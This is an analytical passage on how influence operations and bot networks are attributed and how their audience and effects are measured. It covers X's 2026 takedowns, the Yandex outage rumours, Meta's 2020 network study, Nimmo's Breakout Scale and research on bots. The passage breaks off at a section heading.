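People can also plant evidence. During the 2017 US Senate race in Alabama, political operatives who opposed the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, tried to make it look as though a Russian botnet was supporting him. *The New York Times* later obtained an internal report that called this a "false flag" operation. Cyrillic names or pro-Kremlin slogans are poor evidence of a Russian operator because anyone can add them.

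Identical wording is also weak evidence of who is responsible. In the same collection, three members of Twitter's investigations team, Conlon, Nuland and Karan, explain that organisers often distribute text outside the platform and genuine activists then copy it. They also argue that confident attribution shouldn't take priority over stopping the abuse. That makes sense for a platform, which can remove fake accounts without knowing who paid for them. But a government needs to know who is responsible before it accuses anyone. Smith and colleagues warn that a wrong attribution could lead to sanctions against an uninvolved country.

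### X's 200,000 Chinese accounts

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It claimed only that the accounts were connected to each other and to China. It named no operator and gave no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X also didn't detail the ties to China, give figures for engagement or reach, or say what most of the network was doing.

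The 200 accounts that posted about American AI and energy policy were 0.1% of the total. DiResta asks whether they were a dedicated campaign against data centres or one theme in a much larger spam operation. The answer affects any claim about intent, because it would be odd to describe the network as a Chinese plan to slow American AI if the other 199,800 accounts were promoting cryptocurrency.

TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how Darren Linvill of Clemson University checked a small part of X's announcement. Linvill noticed an obscure hashtag, #capacityauction, in X's screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson database that keeps material from suspended accounts. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement, and each had posted only two or three times before X suspended it. X apparently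 waited about seven months to announce the discovery of these accounts, which it had already removed.

Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and told *Business Insider* that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers". That slightly overstates the evidence, since people can read a post without reacting to it, and about 140 of the 200 accounts remain unexamined. But X has published nothing that suggests a larger audience.

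The evidence that the operators are Chinese comes more from OpenAI than from X. Linvill said some of the posts in X's screenshots had already appeared in OpenAI's June report and that the two sets were "very, very clearly connected". OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) reports that the operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT from a country where OpenAI doesn't offer it. They also asked ChatGPT to help edit their own work reports, which discussed how to build credible accounts and avoid detection.

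OpenAI concluded that the ChatGPT accounts "likely originated in China" and that the people using them were "likely" on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The operators also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". This fits a government client, since there is no obvious commercial reason to insult a dissident. But OpenAI didn't name the company or its clients, and didn't show that any client had ordered the posts about data centres. Even if a province did hire the company to manage public opinion, that wouldn't show that Beijing had decided to sabotage American AI.

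Politicians and reporters were less careful. Chris Stewart, a former congressman who founded a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards, told Deseret News (2026) that "it's not just 200; it's probably 200,000", and that China had decided to turn Americans against data centres. Axios wrote of a "suspected" Chinese bot farm, but its headline stated as fact that China was "secretly fueling" the anger.

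Linvill had been sceptical before X's announcement too. A report circulating at the time claimed that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists were working together against data centres. In WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Linvill said of a coordinated Chinese effort, "We haven't found much", and that Chinese state media seemed keener to promote China's own data centres. The accounts that X later announced don't contradict this, since Linvill accepts that the network existed but rejects the claim that it was behind American opposition to data centres.

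There is plenty of evidence that the opposition is real. A University of Pennsylvania survey in August 2026 found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since the spring. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, halted data centre construction there. He said he was responding to constituents and that the decision had nothing to do with China.

Companies that want to build data centres also have an interest in blaming China. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a technology company with a "vested interest". Elon Musk, who owns X, needs data centres for his AI business, and OpenAI needs them too. That is a good reason to want somebody outside both companies to inspect the accounts, though not a reason to think that either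 company invented them.

An unsupported accusation can still hurt real protesters. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) describes how Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned Utah data centre, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later admitted he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit.

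X disclosed even less about the 13,000 accounts it suspended in October 2026. It linked them to Iran, China and Russia but, as Sunil reports, didn't say how many belonged to each. It said it had found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations" and they had targeted candidates "across the political spectrum". Without a breakdown by country, outsiders can't tell whether most of the accounts belonged to one large network or many small ones, let alone who ran them.

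### The Russian bots that didn't go silent

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three Russian data centres belonging to Yandex, the company behind Russia's main search engine. Within a day of the third strike, people on X were claiming that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet and that posting had collapsed among supporters of Germany's far-right AfD party, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. According to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, six of the most popular posts had 6.3 million views between them.

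Their main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, a company that handles a large amount of internet traffic. It showed that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. The fall was real, but most of this traffic comes from Yandex's own search crawler, which can't run without electricity. The chart had no data on social media accounts or political parties. One version, with 674,000 views, put Reform UK's logo next to the chart.

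Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a second chart, this one purporting to show daily activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then 56%. He said this would be telling if confirmed. The chart named no platform or source. The next day the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim under a headline saying pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity had collapsed. America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), which tracked the story's spread, lists an RFE/RL article in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, says the strikes had crippled pro-Kremlin bots.

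Graphika checked the claim against accounts it was already following:

| AfD-related communities | Sunday 4 October | Sunday 11 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts posting | 1,037 | 1,022 | −1% |
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 | −4% |

Over the previous 11 weeks, the number of Sunday posts had risen or fallen by as much as 38% from one week to the next, so a 4% fall is within the normal variation. None of the communities in the viral posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. Graphika saw the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities.

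The idea behind the claim was reasonable. If a group of accounts stopped posting at the moment a building lost power and started again when the power returned, that would be good evidence of where they operated from. But a researcher would have to count posts from particular accounts, compare them with normal variation, and rule out other reasons for a quiet Sunday. The people who shared the chart did none of this. They assumed that Russians ran many of the accounts and did so through Yandex, then treated an unrelated fall in traffic as proof of both.

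Graphika's figures don't prove that Russia runs no accounts in these communities. Operators might use servers elsewhere, and normal variation would hide the silence of a few dozen accounts. In *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an article for the German research centre CeMAS, Holnburger (2026) also concludes that the viral charts were misleading but that the strikes might still have consequences for Russian operations. For example, an operation that depended on Yandex's cloud services could have lost tools or data without any visible effect on political posts that weekend.

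Many people wanted the story to be true because it implied that their opponents' supporters were mostly Russian bots, which they found comforting.

### Who spread the outage theories?

A month later, a series of technology failures hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, among others, and many people suspected a coordinated attack. PeakMetrics, a firm that monitors social media, attributed about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about several of the outages to suspected bots (Sabin, 2026, *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*).

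This is less striking because suspected bots were also common in posts that had nothing to do with conspiracies. During the outage at Workday, a business software company, they accounted for 34% of the conspiracy posts and 27% of the other posts, such as complaints about not being able to log in. Either bots post about everything that is popular, or PeakMetrics' method mistakes a lot of people for bots, which would raise both percentages.

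PeakMetrics had firmer evidence that some of the accounts were connected. During Microsoft's outage, suspected bots posted identical text linking the outage to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and to banking outages in Japan and Paraguay. But nobody knew who ran the accounts, and a PeakMetrics spokesperson said only that most of the activity was aimed at "gaming the platforms' algorithms" and that the company saw some foreign influence in it, but couldn't say how much. A state would game the algorithms, but so would someone trying to earn advertising money from a frightening story.

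On the same day, *National Review* published Rothman (2026), *Suspected Foreign Bots Fuel Conspiracy Theories and Panic Over Tech Outages*. The headline applied "foreign" to the bots in general, although only some were suspected of being foreign. Real people also had doubts about the outages, including Senator Josh Hawley, who said it would be the greatest coincidence in history if they weren't connected.

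### What outsiders can no longer check

Twitter used to let outsiders test its attributions. It connected three of the six networks aimed at the 2022 US midterms to China and the other three to Iran, and released their posts. Six days later, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published an analysis of the networks' behaviour, their audience and the limits of Twitter's attribution. X has released nothing comparable for the accounts it announced in 2026.

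Platforms and outsiders have different evidence, so each can correct the other. A platform can see logins and devices, but only on its own service. DiResta points out that researchers could follow an operation across several services. Their findings did not always support the platform's account. Platforms also learned from one another. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* reports that in late 2023 Meta publicly named 90 accounts on X that belonged to networks it had removed from its own services. When the Stanford researchers looked, dozens were still active on X, including 81 with links to China.

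In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill's colleague Patrick Warren explains that the Clemson team now studies X largely by counting posts. Commercial monitoring tools will report how many posts contain both "Zelenskyy" and "yacht", for instance, without supplying the posts themselves. The team checked the counts against a large sample of full posts. Counts work well for measuring how much people talk about a story, but they are little use for attribution because they can't show, for example, whether forty of the accounts registered on the same afternoon.

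False claims are also harder to disprove quickly, a point DiResta (2026) makes about the Yandex story in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* Graphika could answer the story within two days because it already had years of work and a commercial business behind it. A university researcher starting from nothing would have struggled to get the posts.

### Did the research help to censor people?

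The Stanford observatory closed, and the US government dismantled the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda, amid accusations that such work was a cover for censorship. *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (Guo, Perez de Acha and Sona, 2026) traces how that accusation became Trump administration policy.

Critics make a serious argument that officials can suppress lawful speech indirectly, even though the US constitution stops them from banning it. An official can send a complaint to a university, which can pass it to a platform, and the platform may remove the post to avoid annoying the government. The speaker then loses an audience without any law, order, hearing or appeal. In 2023 a federal judge, Terry Doughty, wrote that the Biden administration's dealings with platforms arguably involved "the most massive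 attack against free speech in United States' history".

Much of the dispute concerns the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Stanford observatory started with other groups to track false claims about the 2020 election. In 2026 Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, released documents as evidence that the Global Engagement Center had used the partnership for "censorship-by-proxy". DiResta, who helped to run the partnership, replies that the documents show that the center sent 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership thought nine were worth passing to a platform. DiResta writes that none of the tips included a request to censor anyone, and that the platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what they received.

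If those figures are right, they answer the charge about the center well, but they don't cover the rest of the partnership's work. By its own account, platforms acted on 35% of the links it reported to them, mostly by adding labels, and removed 13% of the links it reported. Much of the material came from Americans. Someone could accept all of DiResta's numbers and still object that universities shouldn't help decide which Americans' posts stay up.

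The courts haven't settled whether officials went too far. Masnick, whose Techdirt series *disinformation research* firmly sides with the researchers, recounts that an appeals court withdrew nearly all of Doughty's restrictions and that the Supreme Court then threw out the case. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs hadn't shown they had standing to sue, so it never decided that question. A separate lawsuit against the researchers was dismissed in 2026.

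The critics' argument is much weaker against the study of takedown datasets. The platform removed those accounts before handing over the posts, so the researchers couldn't have caused the removal. The researchers also sometimes reported that a supposedly alarming network had no audience. Rogers praised X's August announcement as a shift towards "counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replies that Stanford and Twitter had been exposing foreign operations for years, with more evidence. Soon after Rogers released the documents, a State Department contractor advertised for researchers who could map bot networks.

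### Access under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets qualified researchers request public data from large platforms, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a regulator have also been able to apply for data that isn't public. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides whether to grant access, which for X, Meta and TikTok means Ireland's regulator. Platforms can object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken their security, and they would probably object to sharing the login records that matter most for attribution.

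A legal right to data also does researchers little good if platforms ignore it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Digital Services Act, including its failure to give researchers proper access to public data. National regulators also differ in how much power they have. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that during Spain's general election in November 2026, the Spanish regulator responsible for the law lacked the powers to press platforms to act against disinformation.

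The act also covers only research into risks within the European Union. The 200 data-centre accounts on X posted in English about American electricity bills, so a researcher in Madrid who wanted to know who ran them would first have to explain how they posed a risk within the EU.

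## How many people do these operations reach?

An operation's size is a poor guide to the size of its audience. X's 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts may have had almost no readers. But a group in Kosovo reached about 10.5 million Americans on Facebook in 2020 with one hijacked page and six fake accounts, according to *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). DiResta warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and most published figures about information operations measure effort.

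### Counting an audience

| Measure | How it can make the audience look too big | How it can make the audience look too small |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Thousands of accounts may have no readers | A few accounts may run a popular page |
| Posts | Software can publish posts that nobody sees | One post may spread to millions of people |
| Engagement (likes, shares, replies) | The operation's own accounts can supply it | Most people who see a post don't react |
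| Potential reach (the followers of everyone who posted or shared) | Followers may be fake, inactive or counted twice, and many never see the post | Ranking software also shows posts to people who don't follow the account |
| Views | One person can account for many views, some of them very brief | Screenshots and copies on other services don't count |
| Reach (the number of different people who saw something) | Someone who saw one trivial post counts as much as a daily reader | Accounts that the platform never caught are missing |

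Suppose a fake account with 20,000 followers posts a claim, and an influencer with 100,000 followers shares it. A newspaper could report a potential reach of 120,000. But some people follow both accounts, some followers are fake, and the ranking software shows the post to only a fraction of the rest. The platform's records might show 9,000 views by 6,000 people, and 90 likes, 60 of them from the operation's own accounts. Depending on the measure, the post's reach could be given as 120,000 potential viewers, 6,000 actual viewers or 30 likes from outsiders.

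By a well-known estimate, 126 million Facebook users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts over two years, but not all of them necessarily read any.

Anyone can see how many likes a post has, but only the platform can measure views directly, because its app records which posts appear on each user's screen. X displays a view count under each post, but outsiders can't check it or tell how many different people it represents. Researchers without a platform's records have usually had to guess who saw an operation's posts from who followed or mentioned its accounts.

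Even an accurate count of views is weak evidence of attention. Facebook counts a view once a post has been visible for more than a quarter of a second, so the count can include people who scrolled past the post without reading it.

### 37 million people on Facebook

Appel and colleagues had the records that outsiders usually lack, because their study was part of a joint project between Meta and academic researchers on the 2020 US election. It covers 49 networks that posted to American users between 26 June 2020 and 15 February 2021 and that Meta removed for deceiving people about who was behind them. Meta classed 13 of them as coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The other 36 were financially motivated and mostly used political posts to draw people to websites that earned money from clicks.

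Content from these networks reached at least 37 million adult Facebook users in the United States, or about 15% of those active in the period. On Instagram it reached about 3 million, or 2%. The financially motivated networks reached 27.7 million people on Facebook and the other networks reached 15.3 million, with some overlap. Meta often doesn't announce removals of financially motivated networks, so public lists of takedowns can omit networks with large audiences.

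Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached. Rally Forge, the American marketing firm, ran the largest for the conservative nonprofit Turning Point USA. The Kosovo group, which posted memes and links to websites that copied Fox News articles, came second. Another financially motivated network, labeled FMO34 in the study, came third.

| Network | People who saw its content on Facebook | Saw it from the network's own accounts | Saw it through reshares by outside accounts | Saw it only through reshares |
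|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge | 13.4 million | 1.3 million | 13.0 million | 91% |
| Kosovo group | 10.5 million | 3.6 million | 7.7 million | 65% |
| FMO34 | 9.7 million | 0.5 million | 9.4 million | 95% |

Some people saw the content both ways, so the two middle columns add up to more than the total.

Most of the audience therefore came through apparently organic accounts. About 5.7% of the Facebook users who saw network content, or roughly 2 million people, reshared it. Ferrara similarly found that state operations' own accounts supplied little of the reach of top posts on Twitter. But Meta told the academics little about how it decided which accounts belonged to a network, so some of the apparently organic accounts could be fakes that it missed.

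A network can also reach millions without reshares. One network run from Mexico and Venezuela reached 2.8 million people directly on Instagram, where it accounted for 95% of everyone who saw content from any of the 49 networks. Advertising played a small part overall. Only 12 networks bought adverts, and adverts alone reached about 545,000 additional Facebook users. However, Rally Forge spent about $1.15 million on Facebook adverts, though possibly over a longer period than the study covers.

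Most of the networks had much smaller audiences. Eight of the 49 reached fewer than 1,000 people on Facebook. The five Russian networks, which included remnants of the Internet Research Agency and one run by military intelligence, reached fewer than 60,000 people combined. Meta may have removed some of them before they could grow, but anyone looking only for networks run by foreign governments in 2020 would have missed nearly all of the audience.

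### How much did each person see?

The 37 million figure includes people who saw a single post. Facebook users viewed the network's content 175 million times in almost eight months, an average of 4.8 times for each person who saw any. But about 2.5 million people, 1% of Facebook's active users, accounted for 55% of the views, or roughly 38 each, while the other 34 million averaged about 2.3. On Instagram, 1% of users accounted for 96% of the views. Exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 was also highly concentrated.

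Among people who saw any network content in the 41 days before the election, it averaged 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Less than 10% of everything users saw there was political, so network content made up roughly three in every 10,000 posts of all kinds. For the most exposed 1%, the networks supplied 3% of political content. These percentages come from volunteers in the project's surveys, who were younger and more Democratic than the people the networks mostly reached.

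Much of the content wasn't political. Politics and social issues made up 65% of the Facebook posts by the 13 coordinated networks, but only 32% of posts by the financially motivated networks, which also posted about subjects such as hunting. Some of the 37 million may have seen nothing about politics from these networks.

The total is probably still lower than the number of people reached. Meta didn't catch every network or keep all the data, and the study leaves out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily. The academics couldn't check whether Meta's data were complete. Meta paid for the research and employed 13 of the authors, but academic authors had final control of the paper and the company had no right to block it.

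These figures measure the reach of networks that Appel and colleagues defined by coordination and false identity, not automation. Rally Forge, for example, had workers who each ran several fake profiles and agreed on what to post and when. The study therefore doesn't show that bots reached 37 million Americans.

### Were the people who saw it different?

The networks' viewers were older and more conservative than Facebook users in general. They also spent more time on Facebook and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. These differences held whether people saw the networks' posts directly or through reshares, and whether the network's operators were after votes or money.

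These differences make it hard to find out how the content affected people. Appel and colleagues used survey answers and Facebook records from 72,962 volunteers to study how well people could tell true information from false, whether they thought the 2020 election was legitimate, and how much partisan news they clicked on. They decided in advance to study only networks that at least 500 of the volunteers had seen between two rounds of the survey. Only two qualified, the Kosovo group and one from North Macedonia, both financially motivated. Rally Forge had the widest reach of all but didn't qualify.

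Before any adjustment, volunteers who had seen or reacted to either network's content tended to be worse at telling true information from false, and more likely to click on partisan news. Appel and colleagues then weighted the unexposed volunteers so that, on average, they matched the exposed ones on pre-exposure characteristics: demographics, ideology, voting history, attitudes, media habits, political participation, and previous behaviour on Facebook. For example, if 60% of the exposed group but only 40% of the unexposed group were over 45, each older person in the unexposed group would count as 1.5 people and each younger one as two-thirds of a person.

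The associations shrank as the study adjusted for more characteristics, and most disappeared. For people who had seen the Kosovo group's content, the remaining difference in the ability to tell true from false was −0.022 on the study's scale (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.005). Only two of the 12 adjusted comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level. People who engaged with the Kosovo group's posts clicked on slightly more partisan news, and people who engaged with the North Macedonian posts had slightly more faith in the election, which is the opposite of what one would fear.

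Appel and colleagues don't take this as evidence that the content had no effect, or that it had one. The adjustment works only if the researchers measured everything that affected both exposure and the outcomes. A person who distrusts the media, for instance, may be more likely both to click on a fake Fox News article and to doubt an election result. The researchers adjusted for media trust, but there may be similar traits that they didn't measure. They tested how much an unmeasured trait like this could change their estimates and found the estimates highly sensitive to it. The number of exposed volunteers was also small. Among those with usable answers on telling true from false, 1,067 had seen the North Macedonian content and 202 had engaged with it.

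In experiments from the same project, volunteers whose feeds had no reshares, or showed posts in chronological order, saw less content from the deceptive networks. But they also used Facebook less, and too few had seen network content for the researchers to tell whether the changes reduced exposure to it more than to other content.

### 592,333 tweets without a like

By contrast, *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) concluded that six Twitter networks aimed at the 2022 midterms had not achieved significant engagement. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes. The paper also concluded that real politicians, influencers and members of the public dominated the conversations the networks tried to join.

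That conclusion is sound, but the 84% is hard to interpret because the total includes retweets of other people's posts, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original author. An account that mostly retweets will therefore have many posts with no reactions, even if people see what it shares. One account produced more than 300 retweets a day. The researchers also reported reactions, not views.

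A few networks did better than the average. One network of 16 accounts, which Twitter linked to Iran, sent 3.5% of the tweets but received almost 1.36 million likes, about 55 per tweet. Much of its success came from one persona, "AliciaSmith987", who had 24,319 followers. Her most popular tweet, about the Ukrainian president refusing an offer of asylum, got 29,120 likes. A network linked to China had a persona called "Super Ultra Bella" with 26,473 followers, and three of the network's tweets got more than 10,000 likes each.

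Some of the accounts gained followers by joining "follow-back" groups, in which users promise to follow anyone with the same politics who follows them. Left-wing and right-wing activists both do this. A follower count doesn't show whether the resulting followers are people who eagerly share political posts or people who followed hundreds of strangers in an afternoon and never read their posts.

These two studies don't show that fake accounts succeed on Facebook and fail on Twitter, because the Facebook study counts people who saw something and the Twitter study counts tweets that got no reaction. If Facebook's 49 networks had been ranked only by posts without likes, readers might have overlooked the Kosovo group's millions of viewers. The networks also differed. All six on Twitter had links to foreign countries, while the most successful one on Facebook was American and many of the rest were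 trying to make money. On both platforms, a few accounts or networks reached most of the audience, while many others reached almost no one.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who find a new operation usually don't have view counts, but they still have to decide how urgent it is. In 2020, Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later worked for Meta and co-wrote the 2026 Facebook study, proposed a way to do this in *The Breakout Scale*, which sorts operations into six categories by how many platforms and communities they have reached. A community here is a group of like-minded people who get their news or other content from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Nimmo gives examples of each category in an essay for the collection edited by Smith and colleagues.

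| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | Twitter bots that only retweet one another |
| Two | It is on several platforms but doesn't leave its original community, or it reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without attracting attention |
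| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in four places, including Hong Kong and Pakistan, picked up its content |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that included two tweets from Internet Research Agency trolls |
| Five | A celebrity or prominent politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets rescue group |
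| Six | It causes action in the real world, or poses a credible risk of doing so | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation called Indian Chronicles |

Nimmo advises watching a Category One or Two operation quietly until there is enough evidence to identify who runs it. Publicity could push a Category Three operation into the news, so an investigator may do better to tell the platforms first. Content in Categories Five and Six already has a large audience or real consequences, so there is more reason to expose it immediately.

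The published descriptions of the networks from 2020 and 2022 are detailed enough to suggest a category for each:

| Network | Evidence | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge | Active on Facebook and Instagram, with millions of reshares on Facebook | Two, or Three if it also spread between communities on Instagram |
| Kosovo group | Hundreds of thousands of reshares on Facebook, plus its own copycat websites | Two |
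| 10Votes (linked to Iran) | Accounts on at least five platforms, and a local NBC station quoted one of its tweets | Four, briefly |
| EvenPolitics (linked to Iran) | Twitter accounts and a website, with little sign of wider sharing | Two |
| AliciaSmith987's network (linked to Iran) | Popular among left-wing users on Twitter | One or Two |
| Super Ultra Bella's network (linked to China) | Popular among Trump supporters on Twitter | One or Two |
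| Anti-Rubio accounts in Florida (linked to China) | Twitter and Facebook, and no tweet with more than 78 likes | Two |
| Pro-China network | 1,872 Twitter accounts, with little response to their posts about elections | One |

A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. The Kosovo group reached 10.5 million people but probably stays in Category Two. 10Votes, which posed as a progressive campaign group, had only 2,244 followers on its main Twitter account, but it reaches Category Four because the television station quoted its tweet about a real voting rights event. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas also shared its endorsement on Facebook, and John Fetterman, then running for the US Senate, thanked it for its support. Whether a county candidate is prominent enough for Category Five is a matter of judgement.

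Nimmo designed the scale to show an operation's potential for impact from evidence available at the time, not to count viewers or measure changes in opinion, so the mismatch isn't a mistake in the scale. Reaching new audiences matters because the old one may already agree with the message. But an operation's category can't substitute for an estimate of how many people saw its content.

An operation's category can also rise suddenly. Secondary Infektion spent most of its existence in Category Two, but reached Category Five shortly before the 2019 British election, when the opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presented trade documents that it had leaked online. The documents attracted national attention, whereas hundreds of the operation's forgeries had been ignored. Spamouflage got a similar boost when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo therefore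 recommends rating individual moments in a long operation, and keeping records of unsuccessful operations in case their operators eventually get lucky.

The scale works poorly for operations that don't want a mass audience. Harassment that drives one exile off social media could succeed completely without leaving Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) makes a related criticism, citing a commercial service that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The service used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to run fake personas for clients. Anthropic argued that such operations should be measured by how well personas build relationships and join communities, as well as by how widely their posts spread. Researchers also disagree about what "impact" means. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* points out that it could mean online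 reach, real-world events, or changes in attitudes and behaviour.

### Do bots help content spread?

Much of the early research concerned false news on Twitter. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues reported in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017, published in a journal in 2018) that bots played a disproportionate part in spreading articles from unreliable sources around the 2016 US election. Bots were especially active just after an article appeared, before it went viral. They also mentioned and replied to users with many followers, and real people retweeted the bots' links. The study led many people to believe that bots were a major cause of the spread of false news.

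Another 2018 study, by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, seemed to contradict this. They followed rumours that fact-checkers had judged true or false through about 126,000 chains of tweets, which involved some 3 million people over more than a decade. False news travelled faster and further than true news. But bots sped up both kinds, so people were responsible for the difference.

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, compared how often Twitter users retweeted different kinds of account. They studied about 880,000 users during France's yellow vest protests in late 2018 and about 630,000 during Catalonia's independence referendum in 2017. Their software classed roughly four in ten accounts as unverified bots. Less than 1% were verified accounts that behaved like bots but belonged to news organisations, journalists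 and public figures. These received far more retweets than chance would predict.

The researchers established this by shuffling the labels "bot", "human" and "media" among the accounts many times and comparing the results with the real data. The verified accounts' advantage remained after the researchers allowed for how many followers each account had and how often it retweeted others. Unverified bots retweeted more than expected but didn't get similar attention, and they were only slightly more central than ordinary people in the network of retweets.

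The three studies can all be right because they measured different things. Suppose an unreliable website publishes an article, bots make 30 of its first 100 shares, and 10,000 people then share it. Bots account for only about 0.3% of all the shares. Shao and colleagues would notice the bots' early activity. If the bots also promoted true stories, Vosoughi and colleagues would find that the bots didn't explain why false stories did better. If most people retweeted a celebrity who had shared the article, González-Bailón and De Domenico would find the celebrity at the centre of the network.

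None of them shows whether the article would have gone viral without the bots. Software that automatically shares everything from a website will always be among the first to share each article, whether or not it later goes viral. Operators may also choose to promote stories that are already doing well. An early share can help a post spread by influencing the ranking software or by reaching someone famous, but its timing alone doesn't show that it did.

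Mistakes in bot detection add to the uncertainty. Shao and colleagues identified bots with Botometer, a tool that several of them worked on and that is prone to false positives. A bot share of 40% in ordinary political discussions is also hard to accept without hand-checked samples. If many of the "bots" in the French and Catalan data were people, that would help explain why the average bot looked much like the average person, and a small number of effective bots could be hidden among them. González-Bailón also told the Annenberg School for Communication, in *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, that further studies would have to test whether bots had more influence by hijacking hashtags or manipulating ranking software.

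Studies of accounts that Twitter attributed to states avoid part of this problem, because they don't use a bot score to decide who belongs to an operation. Salamanos, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *On the Influence of Twitter Trolls during the 2016 US Presidential Election*, searched 152.5 million election tweets and found 822 state-linked accounts. They traced how links shared by these accounts spread through the network. They assumed that a user who shared a link had got it from an account that had already shared it and that the user had earlier replied to or mentioned. Real users started and drove the viral chains, and only four of the state-linked accounts had substantial influence. The evidence is indirect, since the data were a sample that didn't include retweets. The result agrees with Ferrara's finding, but both studies relied on the same Twitter list of 8,275 accounts, so the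 agreement is weaker support than it would be if their sources were independent.

In *Do Bots Do It Better?*, Polychronis and Kogan (2025) compared automated and human-run accounts within state operations and found that the automated ones did worse on every measure of success. People did most of the work in these operations, with bots in a supporting role.

Polychronis and Kogan also found that an account's job, whether mainly producing content or mainly amplifying it, mattered much more than any other factor they studied, including automation. An account that only likes and retweets gives people little to react to, so it will appear unsuccessful even if it helps another account's post reach thousands of readers. The near-empty accounts in RT's bot farm, for example, would fail almost any test of their own popularity. To find out whether they helped other accounts' posts spread, a researcher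 would need the platform's records of how far those posts travelled and a comparison with similar posts that didn't get the extra likes.

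## Do they change beliefs, votes or what people talk about?

To show that an operation changed anyone's opinion or vote, researchers need to know who saw its posts, compare them with similar people who didn't, and have enough people in the first group to detect a difference. Very few studies come close to meeting all three requirements.

Finding similar people to compare is the hardest part, because operations tend to reach people who already lean towards the message. Suppose 200 of 1,000 Americans are strong Republicans, pro-Trump troll posts reach 40% of them and 5% of everyone else, and the posts have no effect.

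| | Voted for Trump, among those who saw the posts | Voted for Trump, among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Republicans | 76 of 80 (95%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| Everyone else | 16 of 40 (40%) | 304 of 760 (40%) |
| Total | 92 of 120 (77%) | 418 of 880 (48%) |

People who saw the posts were 29 points more likely to vote for Trump, but the posts changed nobody's vote. Correlation was also misleading in the survey analysis by Appel and colleagues, where most of the apparent associations disappeared after adjustment.

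Showing troll posts to randomly chosen users would separate the posts' effect from differences between those who see them and those who don't, but Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, ruled it out as "highly unethical". The next best method is to survey the same people before and after exposure and check whether those who saw the posts changed more than those who didn't. This accounts for fixed differences, such as having always been a Republican, but not for changes that were already under way. Someone who warms to Trump over the summer may then start following pro-Trump accounts and see more troll posts as a result.

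Researchers usually measure effects on attitudes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is six points. The smallest effect a study can reliably detect depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. For a simple comparison,

standard error ≈ √(1 / number exposed + 1 / number not exposed)

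in standard deviations, and an effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error for the study to have an 80% chance of finding it.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

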